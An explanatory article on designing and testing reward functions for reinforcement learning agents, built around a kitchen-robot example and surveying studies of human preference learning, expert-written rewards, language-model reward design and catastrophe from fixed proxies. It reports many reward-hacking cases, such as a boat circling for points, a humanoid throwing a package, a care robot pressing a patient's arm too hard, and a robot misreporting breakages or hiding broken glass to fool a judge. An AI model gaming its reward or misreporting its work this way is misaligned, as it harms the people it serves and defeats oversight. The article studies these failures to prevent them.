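People have to keep judging while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the model's rewards kept rising while the real score collapsed. When judging continued throughout training, the real score dropped only temporarily,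 since people could mark down each new trick as it appeared.

### What comparisons can't settle

If two clips are equally long, adding 3 to the reward on every step raises both totals by the same amount. People's choices between the clips therefore can't show whether the 3 belongs there, even though a constant like this made the chess agent stall. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the standard method did catastrophically badly on tasks that can end early unless they corrected for the unknown constant. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. For the kitchen robot, the designer could set the constant by hand so that a step on the charger is worth 0.

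Choices also give little information about how much better one result is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a person comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one comparing 10 and 100. This matters for gambles. In one of Knox and colleagues' proofs, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A person who never makes a mistake ranks the three results the same way in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons of these results can't determine whether the robot should take the risk.

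Inconsistent answers help because designers can use the logistic formula to estimate the size of the gap between two outcomes from how often people choose each one. This works poorly when everyone makes the same choice, as with a broken heirloom and a clean spoon. The designer can instead ask people directly about gambles, as when setting weights for a fixed list of variables.

### The top of the ladder

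People judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it, but the standard formula assumes that they only add up the rewards within it. Someone comparing two chess clips will usually prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, because they expect that to lead to a win. A model fitted to this choice with the standard formula will assign reward to capturing queens, as if that were part of the goal.

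In the example of the robot at the sink, the true reward is 0 for waiting, -1 at the sink and 20 for finishing. Suppose the residents judge each step by its reward plus the reward they expect afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the residents compare only single steps from the same situation, and make enough comparisons, the standard fit returns the value of each situation instead of its reward. If waiting is set at 0, the sink gets about 18.3 and finished dishes 19.6. A robot that stands at the sink forever then collects 18.3 on every step, while one that washes up averages only 0.7. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but by their means-and-ends theorem, even a small share of value can be enough to keep the robot at the sink.

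In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key, so reaching the top of the ladder is a sign of progress. Van Roy reports that an agent trained on people's choices climbed to the top and stayed there. Van Roy credits the experiment to Christiano and colleagues, but the seven games they used did not include Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues did use it, and their paper describes similar failures but doesn't mention the ladder.

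Their human judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. The judges also marked down deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. A simulated judge that always chose the clip with more points produced a much better player. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and this game is unusually sensitive to errors. Those mistakes explain part of the difference, so the evidence doesn't show that rewarding progress was the only cause.

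The same habit helped in other games, such as the racing game Enduro, where an agent has trouble discovering how to overtake by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues' judges favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. Judges who reward progress in effect add a shaping reward, with the same benefits and dangers as one written by hand.

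### Judging the decisions in a clip

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) - [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the return that the best policy would get from that situation on. Suppose every step costs 1 until a glass is in the cupboard, and the robot starts six steps away:

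| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the cupboard | -2 | -6 | -4 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | -2 | -6 | -8 | 4 |

The standard formula predicts an even split, because both sums are -2. Replacing the sum with negative regret gives the first clip a 98% chance, which is closer to what most people would choose. When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model compares each action with the best one available, regardless of the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if it wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind always identify the best policies, including in the gamble where the standard method failed.

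The researchers tested the idea on people by teaching online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost $1 or $2. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These errors mean that the typical probability given to the choice a person actually made was 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

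With small samples of these choices, reward functions learned through the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned through the summed-reward model. With large samples, both models reached that level. The researchers had even collected a second batch of choices specifically to help the summed-reward model. But the participants knew the rules and rewards exactly, whereas residents watching a robot in a real kitchen may not recognise the best decision.

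The standard method has nonetheless worked well in many applications. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge by regret but the program assumes they are adding up rewards, the program learns a reward of 0 for the best action and less for any other. Shaping produces the same reward when the potential is the true value, so the best policies stay the same.

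This and the result about the sink can both hold because the two learned rewards differ in one term. Regret subtracts the value of the situation in which a step begins. Staying at the sink then earns about -1.4 a step, which is the true reward of -1 minus the 0.37 that the best policy averages. In Marklund and colleagues' case, the learned reward depends only on the situation, so the robot earns the sink's high value again on every step.

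Small errors in the learned function can bring the problem back. If it gives slightly more than 0 to each move in a loop, such as taking a plate out and putting it back, the robot earns more reward the longer it repeats the loop.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model can misread what people want when they are wrong about how the world works. Suppose Ann prefers clips in which the robot carries pans into the back corridor, because she believes the corridor is a shortcut to the pantry. The robot has data showing that the corridor is a dead end. If it interprets her choices as if she had the same information, it can explain them only by inferring that she likes having pans in the corridor.

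Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid this by scoring each clip as

sum of rewards + V(end)

and learning both parts from the choices. Here V stands for what the person expects to follow, whether or not they are right. The model can then give the corridor a high V and no reward, and the robot trains on the reward alone. If people really do just add up rewards, the model can learn a V of 0 everywhere, so it also covers the standard case. It can still fail if people judge by regret and have false beliefs.

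They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the pace of the contractors in 2017, that would take 12 to 21 hours of judging, and a kitchen has far more situations than this grid.

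Learning is faster if both clips end in the same situation, because V(end) then cancels out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this idea by comparing whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state, so that adding up rewards gives the same answer as including expected returns. But a choice between two long trajectories reveals less about which step made the difference. Residents could compare the kitchen robot's complete evenings after the morning check, when little of the future is left to guess.

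### Changing how people judge

The designer can also try to make people's choices fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*: showing people each clip's summed reward or regret, training them to work it out themselves, and changing only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to add up rewards, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret.

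Most of the experiments used the delivery game. In one experiment, people trained on that game and then judged clips from a different game. Another experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. This randomness makes regret differ from the change in expected return, which includes luck, so the researchers tested a separate question for each measure.

| Method | Target | People, method / control | Did choices move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
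|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | summed reward | 39 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Show the number | regret | 43 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Train people | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes | no, worse |
| Train people | regret | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Train on another game | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Train on another game | regret | 10 / 10 | no clear change | yes |
| Change the question | summed reward | 9 / 9 | yes, slightly | yes |
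| Change the question | regret | 9 / 9 | too little to rule out chance | yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | change in expected return | 10 / 10 | too little to rule out chance | yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | regret | 10 / 10 | too little to rule out chance | mixed |

Showing the number requires the designer to already know the reward function, so it is no use in practice. Training clearly affected people's choices, but the choices of those who learned to add up rewards produced worse reward functions. The researchers attribute this to the limits of summed reward described above, which would remain even if people answered perfectly. Training for regret didn't carry over to the second game, perhaps because it tired people out. But in that game, even untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward.

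Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works comes from groups of nine or ten people. In the tunnel experiment, the question meant to encourage judgments of expected return significantly moved choices towards regret instead. A designer who rewords a question should check how the new wording affects choices. For the kitchen robot, the safer course is to ask residents which clip shows better decisions and fit a regret model, since people already tend to judge by regret.

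### Demonstrations and written rewards as evidence

If the residents can do a job themselves, the designer can record them and look for a reward function under which their behaviour scores at least as well as the alternatives. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Its main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives 0 for everything. The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but habits and limits also affect what people do. If Ben walks around the counter because he can't reach across it, the learned reward function may favour the detour. Christiano and colleagues also note that people can't easily demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is very different from theirs.

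Demonstrations are also useful as a starting point. Ibarz and colleagues had agents imitate an expert before learning from up to 6,800 comparisons, which typically halved the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, but with demonstrations and a simulated judge they averaged about 3,000 points, compared with the expert's 33,220. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, the demonstrations made the agent perform worse.

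An existing reward function is also evidence about the designer's true goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. The robot assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour in the kitchens the designer had in mind, and infers which true goals would have made it a sensible choice. Suppose none of those kitchens had a pot of basil on the counter. A weight of 0 for the basil and a penalty of 10 for losing it would have worked equally well there, so the robot can't rule out either. In the earlier example, reaching across the pot gained 0.6 points. If the pot falls four times in five and the robot estimates a one-in-ten chance that the penalty is 10, the expected loss is 0.8 points, so it walks around. The method requires a lot of computation because the robot must work out what behaviour each possible reward would have produced. It also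 helps only with things the robot can represent as separate features, and a robot that is cautious about everything new may get little done.

### When a model does the judging

Long recordings take people a long time to compare. Van Roy lists several ways AI models can do part of this work. A model can choose between two trajectories and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. Two models can argue about which trajectory is better, and a person decides. In constitutional AI, people write down the principles behind their choices, and a model judges how well each trajectory follows them.

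A rubric makes such principles more specific. It lists criteria with a weight for each, and a language model checks which ones a piece of work meets. This suits tasks without a single correct answer. Suppose the kitchen robot leaves the residents a note every evening:

| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything that broke | 5 | no | yes |
| Gives the location of the leftovers | 2 | yes | yes |
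| Is under 60 words | 1 | yes | no |
| Is polite | 1 | yes | yes |
| Reward (share of the 9 points) | | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The separate marks make it easy to see why a note scored badly. But the designer has to choose the weights, which raises the earlier questions about exchange rates. The rubric also ignores anything it doesn't list, such as a false claim that the cat broke the glass. A language model that reads only the note can't tell whether anything broke, so the robot could earn full marks for the first criterion by reporting that nothing did. The judge also needs the residents' count of the glasses.

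For physical work, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace a resident in comparing two camera images. It can also estimate how much of a task is complete. It can judge qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether a table looks neatly laid, but it can't detect a cracked plate hidden at the bottom of a stack.

An estimate of progress is also closer to a value than to a reward. If the robot received the estimate as its reward on every step, it could keep collecting a high reward by leaving one pan in the sink. The designer should therefore use the estimate as a potential.

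Using a model in place of human judges still carries the danger that Ibarz and colleagues found in reward models that no longer received new judgments. A judge that never changes keeps the same blind spots, and training reinforces behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that exploits them. Residents should therefore keep checking some of the judge's decisions, especially when scores rise quickly.

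### Whose judgments count

In many experiments, the judges were people with no stake in the result. Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, while Christiano and colleagues used their own choices to teach the backflip. The delivery experiment excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. This was reasonable because the researchers had set the goal, but in a household, excluding someone's answers means deciding that their wishes don't count.

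People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. They also cite findings that raters interpret the same written principles differently, and that combining conflicting judgments can give unstable or unfair results.

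The standard method treats disagreement as noise. If three of four residents prefer candles on the table, the best fit gives candles a lead of 1.1 points. If they split two against two, the lead is 0, the same as if nobody cared. The fit doesn't show whether the minority is mildly disappointed or allergic to the smoke. It also gives every answer equal weight, so if Ben judges 30 pairs and the other three residents judge 10 each, half the data is his. And if the majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cem form a cycle among a spotless kitchen, a quiet evening and an early finish, equal numbers of answers from each resident give all three outcomes the same reward, although every resident has a clear favourite.

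The designer can fit a separate reward model for each resident, which keeps the disagreement visible but requires more answers from everyone. Adding the models together still gives more weight to residents who answer consistently than to those who often change their minds, because the formula turns consistent answers into large differences in reward. Rescaling every model to the same spread removes that advantage, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about the kitchen. The residents' choices between clips don't determine how to combine their rewards, so the residents have to agree on a method.

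## Testing the reward and revising it

The first version of a reward function usually contains a mistake. Most designers write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. This loop exposes many mistakes, but a designer who judges every version with the same algorithm in the same few situations can end up with a reward that works only under those conditions.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had used trial and error. To judge a new version, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Only two scored example trajectories, which a designer can do without training an agent. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole.

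### One reward, several learners

Booth and colleagues studied the loop in Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world in which most experts ranked situations from pleasant to unpleasant. The grid has food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent lives for 200 steps, and on each step it moves, eats or drinks. Eating prevents hunger for one step, but only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty. After the agent drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger.

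A reward function for this world consists of four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

Setting a and b to 0 and c and d to 1 reproduces the task metric. Designers often add reward for not being thirsty, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

A reward function is overfit if it beats an alternative under the conditions the designer tested but does worse across a wider range. To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple standard algorithm, and varied its settings. With rewards of -1, -1, -1 and 0.1 for a, b, c and d, the agent avoided hunger on about 47 of its 200 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but on only about 6 when it was 0.99.

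The researchers then ranked all the reward functions by the task metric and compared the rankings. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, partly because the discount factor affects which policy is best. The learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, doesn't affect the best policy, but agreement between two learning rates was still only 0.11. Random variation between training runs also lowers these figures.

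Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions written by experts, the agreement ranged from -0.08 to 0.25. This makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly, because a reward tuned for one can make the others look worse than they are.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could watch the task metric during training.

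When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions had a best policy that did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, 16 of the 30 (53%) failed. One participant reasoned that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and set the rewards at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, -0.35 for being only thirsty, and -1 for being both.

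These numbers favor the wrong behavior when they are added up over a run, even though each looks sensible on its own. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty. It collects 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 - 9 × 1 = 3.7 in 28 steps. Staying at the water would have earned it 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

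The researchers also checked whether participants had overfitted their rewards. They looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did clearly better than the one they submitted. One participant replaced -0.1, 0.1, -0.1 and 1 with -5, 15, 5 and 100, and with one algorithm the average number of steps without hunger fell from about 28 to 0.2. The two sets of numbers have similar proportions, so the increase in their size probably caused much of the drop.

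The 68% is a generous count. The discarded reward had to win by only four steps per run with any one of the three algorithms, and the researchers ignored the algorithm the participant had chosen. The failures in the harder layout are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how well any agent learned.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it, as is done with the discount factor. In their study, every available algorithm could learn from the task metric, so the second reward was unnecessary, but 97% of participants still added shaping.

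### Rewards written by non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward.

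A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end. A reward was a table that gave points for taking an action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers computed the best behaviour under each reward table and compared it with the video.

| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
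| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlighted facts that stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, regardless of action | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had expected goals to be easier than reward tables. But in the original version, many people listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later put it down. A reward table can include such intermediate steps without making the task impossible. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the difference between goals and reward tables nearly disappeared.

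People still preferred goals. In the original version, writing a reward took an average of 149 seconds, compared with 82 for a goal, and participants rated it as more work. Another 15 people read a finished goal or reward and picked which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

These tasks were much easier than tidying a kitchen. Each had six or seven facts, nothing depended on chance, and the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop, so nobody could accidentally reward it for putting the same plate away repeatedly. Participants also saw exactly the behaviour their rewards had to produce. The reading test is more encouraging for the kitchen, because it suggests that residents could read a short reward table and predict what the robot would do.

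### Letting a language model write the code

A language model can take over the writing and revising. *Eureka* (2023) introduced a loop that many later methods have adapted:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as programs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. A scoring program measures how well each policy does the task.
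4. The language model receives the best reward function and a summary of its results, and writes the next batch.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the reward function with the best score.

The model writes several versions because any one may fail to run or may train a poor policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight reward functions in the first round ran without errors, but the best trained a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst trained one that never succeeded.

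That paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. Researchers usually test each method with its own code, language model and training budget, so it is hard to tell why one scores higher. BIRD represents 14 published methods as settings of a single program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward function. Five of the six had the same budget of 40 trained policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and recombines them, did best on most of the tasks, and the other five methods were hard to tell apart.

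The researchers then switched on 30 design choices individually, in up to three methods and on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- testing the version of a policy that had earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking reward functions by task success
- letting the language model see the last four exchanges

Most of the other choices, including advice on how to write rewards, had small or uncertain effects. With 30 comparisons, one choice could look helpful by luck. The first choice has some further support, because the researchers included it in two new methods that ranked first and second overall, even when they excluded the tasks used to develop those methods.

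They also measured how far each reward function was from the one supplied with the benchmark, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The search found rewards that trained better policies without getting closer to the benchmark's statement of the task, so a designer should not read the winning code as a description of the goal.

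### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet scored about 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as the kitchen robot's bonus for putting away the same plate did.

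*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer case, in which a simulated humanoid was meant to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. A reward function produced by Eureka's method led the robot to throw the package there instead. The success test checked only where the package ended up, so it gave the loop no signal to revise the reward.

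Their own method adds a vision-language model that breaks the instruction into parts, watches videos of the trained policy and explains which parts went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, it produced behaviour that matched the instructions more closely, with about the same success rate. But another vision-language model graded the match, and the two models may miss the same errors.

BIRD checked its benchmark scores against human judgment. Two of its researchers rated 257 clips for whether the robot had completed the task, without seeing which method had produced each clip. The table shows the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

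| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simple manipulation with a robot arm (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
| Simple movement and balance (MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
| Assistive care (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

Assistax simulates a robot arm that helps a patient with tasks such as eating, brushing teeth and scratching an itch. One scratching policy earned at least 75% of the reward that the benchmark counts as success, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax measure of human preferences, so the simulator could already detect a problem that didn't show in the main score.

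Watching the clips wasn't a reliable safeguard either. On the care tasks, the two raters scored the robot higher on average than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place, let alone how hard. Two raters are too few for precise figures, and the plausible range for the 0.36 is 0 to 0.76. The force on the patient's arm, however, doesn't depend on their ratings.

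For the humanoid, the researchers also wrote policies by hand to check the reward for loopholes, so they didn't have to rely on a learning algorithm to find them. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place earned about as much reward as the best trained policies.

A vision-language model used as a judge was least accurate on the best policies. Its ratings of those policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A loop that relies on such a judge gets less useful guidance as its policies improve.

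### When the agent is very capable

A boat going in circles is harmless, and its designer can change the reward and try again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an extremely capable agent whose reward stays fixed.

In their model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens. The true reward gives each outcome a value between -1 and 1, and the designer supplies a proxy reward that captures only part of it. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they assign value to outcomes and not to the actions that led to them. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

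The researchers compare this agent with two others. The first chooses a policy knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little damage. The second knows the environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to what the designer wants, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would choose. The researchers assume that the second agent does much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two agents' values.

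Their main theorem says how much information the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ D / p

I is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. The probability p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where this is highest. D depends on the gap between the threshold, v, and the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, u, which includes a margin for variation:

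D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 - v) log₂((1 - v)/(1 - u))

If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, so at four seconds per choice, people would have to judge clips for about 500 years without a break.

An example shows why p matters so much. If outcomes fall into a billion groups and only one group will turn out to be possible, a designer who doesn't yet know which one has to write a reward that picks out good outcomes in every group, which takes about 4 bits per group. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, the researchers suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

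The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, and that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. People's wishes don't fit these assumptions. For example, a household that dislikes a broken glass will probably dislike a broken cup too. A second theorem allows for groups of equally valuable outcomes, and replaces p with the chance of reaching a group. If residents regard all evenings with clean, unbroken dishes as equally good, and the robot can nearly always produce one, that chance is close to 1 and the requirement drops to about 4 bits. The theorem then no longer rules out the reward, although the reward may still be unsafe.

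Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps this much in practice, because similar outcomes may all be possible or all be impossible. The danger of a fixed reward therefore depends on how well an agent can generalise from what people have told it. The researchers leave this question to future work.

A third theorem shows that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy if the designer limits the agent's ability to optimise it. Designers already do this by keeping a policy close to a trusted one or stopping training early. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but gives no method for finding it, and any limit also restricts what the agent can achieve.

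The designer can also keep updating the reward while the agent works, a case the theory doesn't cover. For the kitchen robot, this is the usual process of watching what it does and revising the reward. It works only if the household can recover from whatever goes wrong between revisions.

### The case for a research field

Steven Byrnes, who works on reinforcement learning agents and neuroscience, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers pay far too little attention to designing reward functions. A reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect. Swapping the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero would make the same algorithm extremely good at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

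Byrnes expects developers to build agents of this kind with human-level general intelligence, and believes the wrong reward would make them indifferent to whether people live or die. A penalty for lying, for example, punishes getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects. Byrnes proposes studying the brain's innate drives, such as pain and hunger, because they somehow lead many people to care about others.

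Several readers objected to parts of the argument. Byrnes notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One reader replied that people have spent a century redesigning cars, roads and rules to suit human drivers, and that a learner has watched others drive since childhood. Another added that these advantages and evolution, rather than better reward functions, explain most of the gap. A third asked why anyone should believe that the brain uses reinforcement learning. Byrnes conceded that the claim is controversial and depends on how broadly one defines the term.

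The objections weaken the comparison between brains and machines more than the case for studying rewards. One reader who agreed with Byrnes extended that case to language models, where reinforcement learning also shapes behaviour. This reader thinks most researchers examine the results of a few existing reward schemes and rarely try others. Booth, Knox and others have begun to study how people write rewards, but mostly in small simulated tasks. Their work doesn't answer Byrnes's question of which reward would make a very capable agent care about people.

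### Testing the kitchen reward

The household's answers led to this reward for an evening:

return = items in place - 8.5 × items broken - 0.02 × minutes - 4 × other complaints

Before training, the designer can describe a dozen evenings, ask the residents to rank them and compare their ranking with the returns. The list should include doing nothing and a few gambles, as in the two checks on the weights, and some evenings with similar returns. For example, clearing all 20 items in an hour with one complaint about noise returns 14.8, while quietly clearing 15 items in the same time returns 13.8. If the residents prefer the quiet evening, the weights are wrong.

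Easy comparisons reveal little about a reward. In one experiment, BIRD checked whether each new reward function scored an expert's behaviour above random behaviour, and the check rejected none of about 600 functions. Even a good list of comparisons covers only the evenings that somebody thought of, and it can't show whether the robot will learn from the reward.

The designer should also choose a task metric before training and keep it out of the reward. A simple one is the number of minutes residents spend putting things right the next morning. This would pick up a greasy pan or a missing sieve, but it can easily miss rare accidents. After 30 evenings without a fire, the true risk could still be almost one in ten per evening. The metric also becomes less trustworthy if the designer keeps revising the reward to improve the metric, so the designer should leave some test kitchens unused until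 the end.

Next, the designer can try to cheat. In a simulator, this means scripting a few bad policies and calculating what they would earn:

| Scripted evening | Items in place | Breakages counted | Minutes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash everything and put it away | 20 | 0 | 60 | 18.8 |
| Put everything away dirty | 20 | 0 | 25 | 19.5 |
| Break a glass and leave the pieces in view | 19 | 1 | 60 | 9.3 |
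| Break a glass and hide the pieces | 19 | 0 | 60 | 17.8 |

Of these cheats, putting the dishes away dirty scores highest, at least until somebody complains. The designer can fix this by counting an item only if it is clean. Hiding the glass gains 8.5 points, so the reward has to use the residents' own count of the glasses. Scripted cheating reveals only the loopholes a person can imagine, and a capable robot may find others.

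The reward then needs testing with a different algorithm, other discount factors and other houses. If it works with only one algorithm, the designer may have overfitted it to that algorithm. At least one house should have the cupboards far from the sink, because many of the experts' rewards failed only when the food and water were far apart. These tests can still miss something that every simulated house leaves out, such as a pot of basil on the counter. They also can't include algorithms that don't exist yet, and a better planner might stay at the sink when today's robot would move on.

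Finally, people should watch the robot work for whole evenings, at first with unbreakable dishes and someone close to the off switch. They need readings of grip force, noise and water temperature next to the video, since viewers couldn't see the force on the patient's arm. BIRD's two raters agreed well on whether a robot had finished a task but less on whether it had done so naturally, so the designer should record each resident's opinion separately. Watching can't reveal damage that takes months to appear, such as wear on a worktop.

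After any change to the reward, the designer should rescore the list of evenings, which takes only minutes. Suppose the designer doubles the penalty for a complaint to make the robot quieter. A full clear-up with two complaints about noise then drops from 10.8 to 2.8 and ranks below the evening with the broken glass.
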